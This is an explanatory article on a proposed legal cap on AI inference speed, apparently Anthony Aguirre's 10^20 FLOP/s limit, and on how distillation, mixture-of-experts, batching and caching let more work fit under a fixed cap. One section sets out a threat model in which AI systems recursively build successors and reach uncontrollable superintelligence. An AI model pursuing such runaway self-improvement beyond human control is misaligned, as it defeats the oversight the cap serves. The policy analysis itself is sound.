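# How Gains in Inference Efficiency Loosen a Fixed Cap on AI Computing Rate

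## What an inference rate cap is and who has proposed one

An inference rate cap is a legal limit on how fast an AI system may compute while it runs, stated in arithmetic operations per second. Its advocates want to keep AI at the level of a tool that people can supervise. As of October 2026, no government has such a cap in force. Existing proposals start from a fixed number, but engineers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, so an unchanged limit allows AI systems to do more every year.

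### Operations, tokens and the cost of running a model

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network. It turns an input into an output through multiplication and addition, using a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers find useful values for these numbers during training. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs from it. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and usually produces its answer one token at a time.

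Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Training is measured by the total number of FLOP it uses, whereas a cap on running AI limits the speed of computation, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

To compute one token, a model uses each of its active parameters (those that take part in computing that token) for roughly one multiplication and one addition. That gives a rule of thumb:

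FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, and generating 50 tokens per second takes about 10^13 FLOP/s. The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, but it is accurate enough for order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Aguirre's two limits

In his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed two hard limits. One is 10^27 FLOP on the total computation that goes into any output of an AI model, which in practice is mostly training. The other is 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a model computes its outputs. He describes both as starting values, "adjustable as appropriate." Developers would have to report their computation to a regulator once it reached 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, at first as documented quarterly estimates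 and eventually as cryptographically certified figures attached to each output.

Aguirre defines the quantities with some care. For any output, he takes every digital computation that could have changed it, including the model's training, the preparation of its data and the work of any other AI model that supplied that data. The sum is the Output Compute of that output. The Inference Compute Rate is then the growth of this sum from one output to the next, divided by the time between them:

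rate = (Output Compute of the next output − Output Compute of the last one) / time between them

Training appears in both terms and cancels, leaving only the computation spent on running the system. For a single network that runs steadily, Aguirre accepts the total speed of the chip cluster running it as an approximation. The exact definition counts operations performed, while the approximation comes close to counting installed hardware. This difference determines which efficiency gains loosen the cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes caps on operations from caps on hardware.

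Enforcement would work through advanced AI chips, which very few firms design and make. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre lists functions that the chips could carry. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also run only under a licence for a set amount of computation, which a "governor" (by default the company that sells the chip) would have to renew. A speed limit on inference could build on the approved lists or on something more sophisticated. In his example of how the limits might come into force, the United States first asks companies to pause training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year it requires remote permission and telemetry for fast-networked clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, and then negotiates an agreement with China and other chip-making countries. An international agency similar to the International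 Atomic Energy Agency would take over the oversight.

### How large the cap is

Aguirre equates the reporting level of 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chip commonly used for AI when he wrote. At that rate, the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is about 100,000 H100s. He also equates the reporting level with about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, which would cost some $5 million. The tenfold gap between neighbouring generations is probably due partly to less precise arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second. Aguirre notes that rated speed can vary by a factor of ten or more with the precision of the numbers, and he proposes 16-bit numbers as the standard, with conversion factors for other precisions.

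It is harder to say what 100,000 H100s can do, but Aguirre makes an estimate based on the speed of human thought. He assumes that a model keeps up with human thought at about 7 tokens per second and that the original GPT-4 uses 560 trillion operations per token. From these he calculates that running GPT-4 at human speed takes about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The cap would then allow about 33,000 streams of text at human speed, or one stream at 33,000 times human speed if the hardware could run that fast.

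The GPT-4 figure looks wrong, though. At two operations per active parameter, 560 trillion operations would require 280 trillion active parameters, but Aguirre himself writes of models with "up to trillions" of weights. If the figure should be 560 billion, human speed takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s and the cap allows about 25 million streams. His figure for a second example, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, also looks too high, but by a smaller factor. He takes about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s from an NVIDIA brochure, while the same rule gives about 6 × 10^12. Part of that gap may come from counting the hardware's rated speed instead of the operations it performed. For plain text generation, at least, the cap is probably much looser than Aguirre suggests.

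The cap is much tighter for models that reason at length before they answer. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from the end of 2024, used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle of the ARC-AGI test. A competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds, so o3 would have had to run at about 10^20 FLOP/s, the entire cap, to match the human pace. Aguirre does not present this as the reason for the number he chose for the cap. But the two estimates show that how restrictive the cap is depends heavily on the task and the model's efficiency, even on the day it takes effect.

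### What the cap is meant to prevent

Aguirre is mainly concerned about a runaway process in which an AI system as good as human researchers at AI research designs a better successor, and each successor does the same. The process ends in superintelligence, meaning capability beyond that of large groups of top experts. He thinks nobody could control such a system, partly because of its speed. He asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose entire staff works at one hundred times her speed. A chief executive with the right people and structure can normally follow the big picture, but he doubts that this one could keep up.

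A limit on training alone would not prevent this, because an operator can speed up a finished model by adding chips. Reasoning models are another reason for a rate cap. Some of their abilities improve when they use more computation on a question, so a developer who had reached the training limit could still make a model more capable by using more computation when running it. A rate cap limits how much computation anyone can use per second but not the total, so a slow system could still use a great deal on one problem if it ran for long enough.

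The cap is the outer limit in a larger scheme. Aguirre calls limits on computation a "somewhat blunt tool" because computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He writes that unless the limit is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) powerful enough to disrupt society. Below the cap, he therefore relies on liability and licensing aimed at systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Developers of these systems would be liable for any harm, even without proof of fault, and would need an approved safety case before release.

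This leaves what Aguirre calls Tool AI, which covers systems that lack at least one of the three properties or remain under guaranteed human control. Much of it needs little computation. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's FLOP. He also expects the limits to influence design. Building a system from smaller components that people can inspect is safer than building one enormous network but may take more engineering, and a cap would make it the practical choice.

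Several legal provisions in the scheme depend on the same unit. Models at least ten times below the caps could escape the strictest liability if their developers simply supplied credible estimates of training computation and maximum inference rate. In the top risk tier, Aguirre would prohibit training or deploying any model that exceeds 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in inference, until an international agreement lifts the cap. If the FLOP/s figure loses its meaning, the exemption, the reporting duty and the prohibition also lose their meaning.

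### Other proposals, and a figure that reached the law

Few others have proposed a limit on speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, compares the thresholds in eight proposals. Four focus on verification and leave the numbers unspecified. Of the other four, two prohibit AI computing above a set speed: Aguirre's proposal and Andrea Miotti's plan, *A Narrow Path*, which would put all frontier development under a single international body.

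| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Speed prohibited above | Speed licensed or monitored from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Scher | 10^24 FLOP | none | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |

Miotti's limit is ten times stricter than Aguirre's and works out to about 10,000 H100s. Aguirre writes that he would also endorse Miotti's plan, but that it requires even more political will than his own.

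The Scher proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. It prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty covers any cluster of chips equivalent to at least 16 H100s. Clusters above this very low threshold are monitored, but the treaty does not limit how fast they may run a permitted model.

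President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) set a reporting threshold in FLOP/s for computing clusters in the United States. It covered any cluster in a single data centre with internal networking of over 100 Gbit/s and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold is the same number as Aguirre's, but it applied to training hardware and required only a report, so an owner could still build a cluster ten times as large. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a little under fifteen months after it was issued.

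The other thresholds in legislation mostly concern training. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note for the law firm Fenwick, Harned cites the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. He also cites California's SB 1047, a bill that never became law, which used the executive order's networking and speed figures but dropped the condition of a single data centre.

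### The weakness Aguirre concedes

Aguirre acknowledges that under his plan, because of better algorithms, "an even lower computation limit would in time be necessary". He adds that the amount of computation might instead become largely irrelevant, so that regulators would have to judge systems by risk or capability. In a footnote, he notes that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable AI systems, he writes, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

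He mentions cheaper hardware in the same passage. Faster, cheaper chips make the cap harder to enforce, because more people can afford a cluster that reaches it and inspectors have more and smaller machines to watch. Unlike better algorithms, though, they don't increase the amount of work that 10^20 operations can do.

The loosening factor, g, is the factor by which the work possible under an unchanged cap grows in a year. After n years, the cap permits g^n times as much work as at the start. With Aguirre's figure of 2.5, that is about 6 times as much after two years, 16 times after three and 98 times after five. After five years, work that once required the entire cap, about 100,000 H100s, would fit on about 1,000, the size at which his reporting requirement begins.

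Aguirre answers that the international agency in his example could lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if that proved safe. He gives no schedule or formula for lowering them. He also argues that a cap that becomes harder to maintain over a decade still provides valuable time.

How much time depends on g, and 2.5 is a poor estimate of g. The figure comes from image recognition, and Aguirre offers it as a condition, not as a forecast for language models. His footnote also doesn't distinguish the computation needed to train a system from the computation needed to run it, and only the second matters for a rate cap.

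## From operations per second to finished work: which gains loosen which cap

What an AI system can get done under a rate cap depends on three things: how much of the chips' speed its operator really uses, how many operations each token takes, and how many tokens a finished task takes. One formula connects them:

tasks per second = R × u / (f × n)

R is the rated speed of the installed hardware in FLOP/s. Utilization, u, is the share of that speed that does useful computation, so R × u is the number of useful operations the chips perform each second. Dividing by f, the operations per token, gives tokens per second. Dividing again by n, the tokens per completed task, gives tasks per second. The formula follows from the definitions of its terms, not from data, so it shows which terms matter under each kind of cap but not how fast they change.

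An installed-capacity cap fixes R, so the loosening factor g is the yearly growth of u / (f × n). A performed-operations cap fixes the product R × u, so utilization no longer affects g, which is the yearly growth of 1 / (f × n).

### Operations per token and tokens per task

Most of f is the two operations per active parameter. The rest is mainly attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a theoretical model of what it costs to run language models for customers, adds this many operations per token for it:

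4 × layers × heads × head size × context length

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, and each layer has 64 heads of size 128, which are comparisons the layer makes in parallel. Its parameters account for 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. Attention adds about 2% to this when the context (the text the model has to take into account) is 1,000 tokens long, but at 100,000 tokens attention nearly triples the total.

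The other term, n, includes the tokens the model reads and writes, including those in failed attempts. If the operator can recognise a failure and tries again, n is the number of tokens per attempt divided by the success rate. A model that uses 1,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds one time in twenty needs 20,000 tokens per completed task. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens and succeeds four times in five needs only 12,500, so longer answers can reduce n.

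Measured values of n vary widely. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* describes tests of 14 open models by Maximilian Dauner and Gudrun Socher, in which reasoning models averaged 543.5 tokens per question and standard models averaged 37.7. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports a much smaller gap. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, though on only five questions. Long inputs can matter even more. Epoch AI estimates that a typical GPT-4o query uses 0.3 watt-hours and that one with 100,000 tokens of input uses almost 40.

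### A worked example at 10^20 FLOP/s

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and the context is short enough to ignore attention. Then f is 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Hardware rated at 10^20 FLOP/s could produce 5 × 10^8 tokens per second at full use, or 1.5 × 10^8 at 30% use. If a task takes 10,000 tokens, the hardware could complete 15,000 tasks per second at 30% use.

Under a performed-operations cap of the same size, the operator may carry out the full 10^20 operations each second, enough for 50,000 tasks. At 30% utilization, this takes hardware rated at 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which the cap allows the operator to own. The table shows the effect of improving one term at a time.

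| Change | Tasks per second, installed-capacity cap | Tasks per second, performed-operations cap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, u = 30% | 15,000 | 50,000 |
| f halved | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| n halved | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| u doubled to 60% | 30,000 | 50,000 |

In the last row, an operator under a performed-operations cap gains money but no extra work: half the hardware now does the same job.

### Why chips run far below their rated speed

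The 30% in the example is generous for text generation. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory before it can compute with them, and it has to do this again for every token. In Erdil's simplest case, a single chip and a short text, the time per token is the longer of two times:

reading time = bytes per parameter × parameters / memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × batch size / rated speed

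The batch size is the number of requests the chip handles together. These requests share one reading of the weights, but each needs its own arithmetic. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second and performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. For a model with 8 billion parameters, reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one request takes 0.016 milliseconds. Utilization with a single request is therefore about 0.3%. The two times become equal at a batch size of about 300. *Minions* (2025), a paper on dividing work between personal devices and data centres, puts the crossover above 100 for most models and hardware.

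A busy provider has enough requests to fill such batches but usually chooses smaller ones. Large models run on many chips at once, and larger batches make these chips exchange more data, which slows responses for every user. Customers pay for speed, and Erdil could match market prices only by assuming that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of the speed at which it arrives. Long texts also limit the benefit of large batches, because the model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a KV cache, which requests in a batch don't share. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that each new token at a context of 100,000 tokens requires reading 36 gigabytes of cache. At batches above seven, reading the cache takes longer than reading the weights, and still larger batches help very little.

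Erdil estimates that chips running Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, reach about 17% utilization when generating text. He expects 50% or more when a model reads its input, because it can process all the input tokens in parallel. He gets the 17% by comparing a price of $0.70 per million tokens with a cost of $0.11 at full use. The $0.11 implies that full use means 70% of the rated speed, the most Erdil assumes a chip can sustain. A regulator who counts installed capacity would use the rated speed itself and get a utilization of about 11%. Epoch AI assumes 10%, partly because open models cost over ten times as much per token as they would at full use. Inferring utilization from prices treats the provider's whole price as cost, so any profit margin makes utilization look lower than it is.

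Figures from real deployments fall in the same range. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the Chinese company DeepSeek's figures for 24 hours of its own service in February 2025, when each node of eight H800 chips generated about 14,800 tokens per second. DeepSeek's model has 37 billion active parameters, so this is about 7% of the chips' rated speed for 8-bit numbers, before counting attention. Attention takes much of this model's computation and could roughly double the figure. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 tokens per second on eight H100s with inputs of 2,000 tokens, or about 10% before attention.

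Output per unit of rated speed also depends on the chip. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) covers the same model on NVIDIA's H20, which has about 15% of the H800's rated speed but more memory. Each node generated 5,700 tokens per second. If a node again means eight chips, they used about 18% of their rated speed and produced 1.7 times as much text per unit of rated speed as the H100s. Under an installed-capacity cap, operators would therefore benefit from buying chips with slow arithmetic and good memory.

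Operators can also raise utilization by serving each user more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 tokens per second per chip when each user receives 50 tokens per second, and 2,965 in the highest-throughput configuration. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives corresponding figures of 74 and 1,376 for the older H100. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 but larger and faster memory, so better memory alone could account for much of the thirteenfold difference at 50 tokens per second per user. This is an extreme case, since the model's 671 billion parameters take up slightly more memory than eight H100s have.

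Utilization can't exceed 100%, however. If Erdil's 70% is the practical maximum, an operator starting at 11% can improve by a factor of about six at most. That gain would loosen a cap on installed capacity considerably, but the operator couldn't repeat it. Neither f nor n has an obvious lower limit so close to its present value.

### Sorting the gains

The formula makes it possible to sort efficiency gains by the term they change.

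| Gain | What changes | Installed-capacity cap | Performed-operations cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) | f falls | loosens | loosens |
| Mixture-of-experts (using only part of the model for each token) | f falls | loosens | loosens |
| Reuse of stored computation | n falls | loosens | loosens |
| Fewer failed attempts | n falls | loosens | loosens |
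| Better batching | u rises | loosens | no effect |
| Faster memory at the same rated speed | u rises | loosens | no effect |
| Speculative decoding (a small model drafts, the large one checks) | u rises, f rises slightly | loosens | tightens slightly |
| Cheaper chips | none of the terms | no effect | no effect |
| Thinner profit margins | none of the terms | no effect | no effect |

Reusing stored computation can produce a large gain. During DeepSeek's 24 hours, users sent 608 billion input tokens and received 168 billion output tokens. For 342 billion of the input tokens, DeepSeek already had results from earlier requests on disk. If every token takes about the same number of operations, DeepSeek served 1.8 times as much text as it could have with the same number of operations and no stored results. This gain would occur under either cap, because the chips don't perform the skipped operations.

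Cheaper chips are different because both caps are already measured in operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) splits the falling cost of training into two steps. Hardware prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine what performance those operations give. The paper also distinguishes an access effect, by which more parties can afford a given performance, from a performance effect, by which a given budget buys more performance. Under a rate cap, cheaper chips have only the access effect, bringing more operators up to the limit. When a provider charges less because competition has cut its margin, that also changes who can afford AI, but each token still takes the same computation. Prices per token can therefore fall much faster than a cap loosens.

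Improving one term can worsen another. Mixture-of-experts lowers f, but with many requests in a batch the chips still have to read nearly all the weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token. By Erdil's simple formula, the batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights grows by the same factor, from about 300 requests to about 5,500. An operator without that many requests loses part of the gain under an installed-capacity cap but keeps all of it under a performed-operations cap.

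According to Erdil, DeepSeek's form of attention makes the opposite trade, roughly quadrupling the arithmetic of attention in exchange for a much smaller KV cache. This makes sense when memory is the bottleneck and chips have spare arithmetic capacity, as they do under an installed-capacity cap. If the regulator counted every operation, the same design would use up the allowance faster. The counting method would therefore influence which models engineers build.

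### Which kind of cap Aguirre proposes

Aguirre describes his limit in two ways, which give different kinds of cap. The exact definition of the Inference Compute Rate, in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, caps performed operations, because chips add nothing to the count while they wait for memory. His approximation by cluster speed caps installed capacity. At 10% utilization, a cluster rated at 10^20 FLOP/s has a true rate of only 10^19, so under the exact definition its owner could build ten times as much capacity. Better batching would loosen the cap only under the approximation.

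The exact definition has a second difficulty. It applies to a series of outputs and counts only computation that could have changed them. Two strangers' conversations with the same chatbot don't affect each other, so on a literal reading each conversation is a separate series. With 100 billion active parameters and 100 tokens per second, one conversation runs at 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, five million times below the cap. A chat service of any size would then be legal. A group of AI agents that exchange messages would be harder to exempt, since each agent's computation can change what the others write. Treating the two cases differently may be sensible, given Aguirre's worry about runaway AI research. But his approximation uses the speed of the whole cluster, which suggests that he means the cap to cover the whole deployment. Legislators would have to specify whether it applies to each series or to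 the deployment.

European regulators face a similar choice in measuring training computation. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* says developers may estimate this computation under the AI Act either by tracking their hardware use or by calculating the operations from the model's architecture. Both methods estimate operations performed, because the hardware method accounts for utilization. For a rate cap, the hardware method would depend on a utilization figure that the operator supplies and has a reason to understate. Rated speed is easier to check, since an inspector can count chips, but a cap based on it would loosen with every gain in u.

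### Where the freed computation goes

If engineers halve f × n, an operator at the cap can complete twice as many tasks. Alternatively, the operator can complete as many tasks as before, but use twice as many tokens on each or switch to a model with twice as many active parameters. Completing more work under a cap doesn't necessarily mean the system is more capable. Twice as many copies of a mediocre programmer can attempt more tasks in parallel, but they are no better at programming.

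The extra copies still pose a risk, however. A comment on the post *Counting AGIs* cites a 2022 estimate by the writer Holden Karnofsky, who argued that whoever created the first human-level AI system could use the computing power that created it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Halving f would double that number without improving any single copy. If the copies do AI research, their number matters a good deal for the runaway process that Aguirre wants to prevent.

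Operators can use much less of the freed computation to speed up a single copy. Erdil calculates that, regardless of cost, the highest speed for one request on H100s is 215 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 and 106 for GPT-4 in its reported design, the latter on 460 chips. Beyond that point, adding chips slows the model down because they spend too long exchanging data. These speeds are 15 to 30 times Aguirre's figure for human thought, far below the 33,000 times that his cap would allow a single stream by his own numbers. Shrinking the model helps, but by Erdil's rule of thumb, speed varies with the inverse square root of the number of parameters. Halving the parameters doubles the tokens available under the cap but makes each copy only about 40% faster.

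Longer reasoning is probably the most direct way to turn spare operations into capability, at least on problems where more thinking helps. OpenAI's o3 would have needed about the whole cap to solve ARC puzzles at a human pace, so halving f × n would allow a second solver or twice as much reasoning on each puzzle. Switching to a larger model is harder because someone has to train it first, which generally takes more computation than training a smaller one. Aguirre's separate limit of 10^27 FLOP on training would still apply.

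## Small distilled models that match much larger predecessors

The most direct way to lower f, the operations per token, is to replace a model with a smaller one that does the same work. A model with a tenth as many active parameters lets an operator produce about ten times as many tokens under either kind of cap. Small models have improved a great deal since 2023, partly because of distillation.

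### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). One variant uses the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The developer runs both models on the same text and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference between their probabilities, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

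loss = sum over all positions and all possible tokens of P × ln(P / Q)

P is the teacher's probability for a token and Q is the student's. If the teacher gives one token 80% and another 20%, while the student gives each 50%, the loss at that position is about 0.19. The loss is zero when their probabilities match. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next, whereas the teacher's probabilities also contain information about the alternatives. Alibaba used this variant for its smaller Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it gave better results than the four-stage process used for the largest models and took a tenth of the chip time.

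The other variant uses worked solutions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe how the Chinese company Sina Weibo made a model with 3 billion parameters this way:

1. They collected problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results, and generated variations of them.
2. Strong teacher models solved each problem several times, writing out all their reasoning.
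3. The developers discarded wrong solutions, code that failed its tests, and any text that overlapped with the tests they planned to use for evaluation.
4. They trained the student to predict the remaining solutions token by token. A second round used only long solutions to hard problems, which an earlier model with 1.5 billion parameters had failed in at least six of eight attempts.

The loss in step 4 is the sum of −ln(Q) over the tokens the teacher wrote. This variant needs only the teacher's text, so a developer can use a teacher that another company owns and sells access to.

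A larger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher produced a better student than an 8-billion-parameter one in a run on 300 billion tokens, and even teachers weaker than the student helped. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter student scored over 8 points higher on two mathematics tests when trained on a mix of long and short solutions than when trained only on long ones.

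DeepSeek made the second variant widely known in January 2025, when it trained several open Qwen and Llama models on solutions from its reasoning model R1. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) tested these models and found that the version with 32 billion parameters scored within about 4% of R1 overall. R1 has about twenty times as many parameters (671 billion), but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the smaller model saves just 14% of the operations per token. DeepSeek's largest distilled model, with 70 billion parameters, needs nearly twice as many operations per token as R1.

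### Other reasons why small models improved

Developers also train small models for much longer than they used to. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, use a standard formula for a model's loss, meaning its prediction error:

loss = a / N^α + b / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so for a given amount of training computation there is a best balance between model size and data. A developer who expects heavy use will choose a smaller model and more data than would be best for training alone, because the extra training happens once, while a smaller N reduces the computation needed for every later token. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

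Aguirre's training limit would hardly restrict training small models on more data. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach 10^27 FLOP only after about 1.7 × 10^16 tokens, over a thousand times as many as Llama 3 was trained on. Developers would run out of useful text first. More data also can't reduce the first term of the formula, so a small model eventually stops improving.

Better data and reinforcement learning also help. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the progress since Llama 1 to larger and cleaner training sets. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards correct answers. Alibaba used 3,995 problems and 170 training steps to raise its largest Qwen3 model from 70.1 to 85.1 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. Small models can also improve quickly at a fixed size. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025)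 lists two versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, released a few months apart. The newer version scored 47.4 on AIME 2025, up from 19.1 for the older one. These scores don't show whether the newer version also writes longer answers, which would use up part of the gain under a cap.

### The Densing Law

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua University and the AI company ModelBest, proposed a single measure for all of these improvements. They define a model's capability density as:

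density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores. A model with 4 billion parameters and a density of 3 therefore performs as well as a reference model with 12 billion.

To estimate this number, they trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve for how the loss on correct answers falls with size. A second curve, fitted to stronger existing models, converts loss into test scores. Working backwards through both curves gives the size of the reference model, trained on a trillion tokens, that would match any given model's score. They applied this method to 29 open models and five tests covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density among available models doubled about every 95 days. Llama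 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of late 2024 reached about 3.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in November 2025. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, gives its main result: across 51 models released up to April 2025, the maximum density doubled every 3.5 months, or grew about 11-fold per year. If operations per token fell this quickly and tokens per task stayed the same, g would be about 11, far above the 2.5 in Aguirre's footnote.

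Several things suggest that 11 is too high. The trend follows only record-holders, not typical models. Some of the record-holders are ModelBest's own MiniCPM models, and Xiao and colleagues trained their reference models on MiniCPM's data. They also had to extrapolate from reference models below a billion parameters to effective sizes of well over ten billion. They acknowledge that some developers optimise their models for popular tests, which inflates the scores. They tested only base models, before any training in long reasoning, so their measure doesn't include tokens per task. They suggest that a future version should count operations instead of parameters.

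In the 2024 version, Xiao and colleagues compared several distilled or pruned models (pruning removes parts of a network) with the originals, and only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its larger counterpart. They suspect that developers trained the others too little.

The preprint *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) makes a more fundamental criticism, that the trend doesn't apply to factual knowledge. Li tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, and examined how the scores of 100 open models depended on size and release date. The Densing Law would predict a gain of about 1.3 percentage points per month at a fixed size, but Li found a gain of 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points per month. Li argues that better training can fit reasoning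 skills into fewer parameters, but individual facts, such as the year a particular museum opened, still have to be stored. Earlier research estimated that models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

### Matched pairs

The table lists individual pairs of models. Its last column compares only the operations for active parameters, leaving out attention.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Operations per token |
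|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | 14 and 32 | 14 and 32 | 2.3 times fewer |
| VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 and 671 | 3 and 37 | 12 times fewer |
| Inkling-Small | Inkling | 276 and 975 | 12 and 41 | 3.4 times fewer |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-397B | 27 and 397 | 27 and 17 | 1.6 times more |

Alibaba released the first pair about seven months apart. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the base version of Qwen3-14B beats that of Qwen2.5-32B on 8 of 15 tests. It scores 62.0 against 57.7 on the mathematics test MATH, but 39.9 against 48.0 on GPQA. At the Densing Law's rate, seven months should have allowed a fourfold reduction in size, but the actual reduction was 2.3-fold. A single pair can't disprove a trend fitted to the best models, but this one falls well short of the trend despite coming from a leading developer.

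VibeThinker-3B shows the largest saving. It scores 76.4 on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, while DeepSeek V3.2 scores 78.3. VibeThinker-3B has over 200 times fewer parameters than V3.2, but uses only about 12 times fewer operations per token, because V3.2 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses a fraction of its parameters for each token.

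Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released Inkling and Inkling-Small two weeks apart in July 2026. The larger model served as a teacher for an earlier version of the smaller one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports scores of 31.6% for the small model and 29.7% for the large one on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent evaluator, places them within a point of each other on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The releases were too close together to estimate a yearly rate from them, but they show that a developer can cut operations per token severalfold within one generation of models.

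For the last pair, The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* reports scores of 59.3 for the newer model and 52.5 for its predecessor on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a computer's command line. The newer model is easier to install and has fewer parameters in total, but it uses all of them for every token. Unlike in the earlier pairs, an operator at the cap could therefore produce fewer tokens with the newer model than with its predecessor.

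### How far the match holds

Factual recall is the clearest weakness. VibeThinker-3B trails much larger models on GPQA, and its 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor was 20 to 40 points behind the leading models, according to *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025). Thinking Machines Lab also says that Inkling still outperforms Inkling-Small on knowledge. Li estimates that making a model ten times smaller lowers its score on factual questions by about 15 points, however recent the model is.

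This may matter less for a rate cap than it appears. Li finds that a mixture-of-experts model's factual recall depends more on its total parameters than on its active ones. Such a model can store many facts without using many operations per token, though it needs more memory. A small model could also look facts up, but it would then have to read more tokens.

Long contexts reduce the share of computation that a small model saves. Suppose a 3-billion-parameter model has 36 layers, each with 16 heads of size 128. By Erdil's formula, attention at a context of 64,000 tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^10 operations per token, three times as many as the parameters require. For the earlier example's 70-billion-parameter model, attention roughly doubles the total. The small model therefore needs 23 times fewer operations per token on short texts but only about 12 times fewer at 64,000 tokens. Its mathematics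 scores are also a poor measure of how well it can use a long document.

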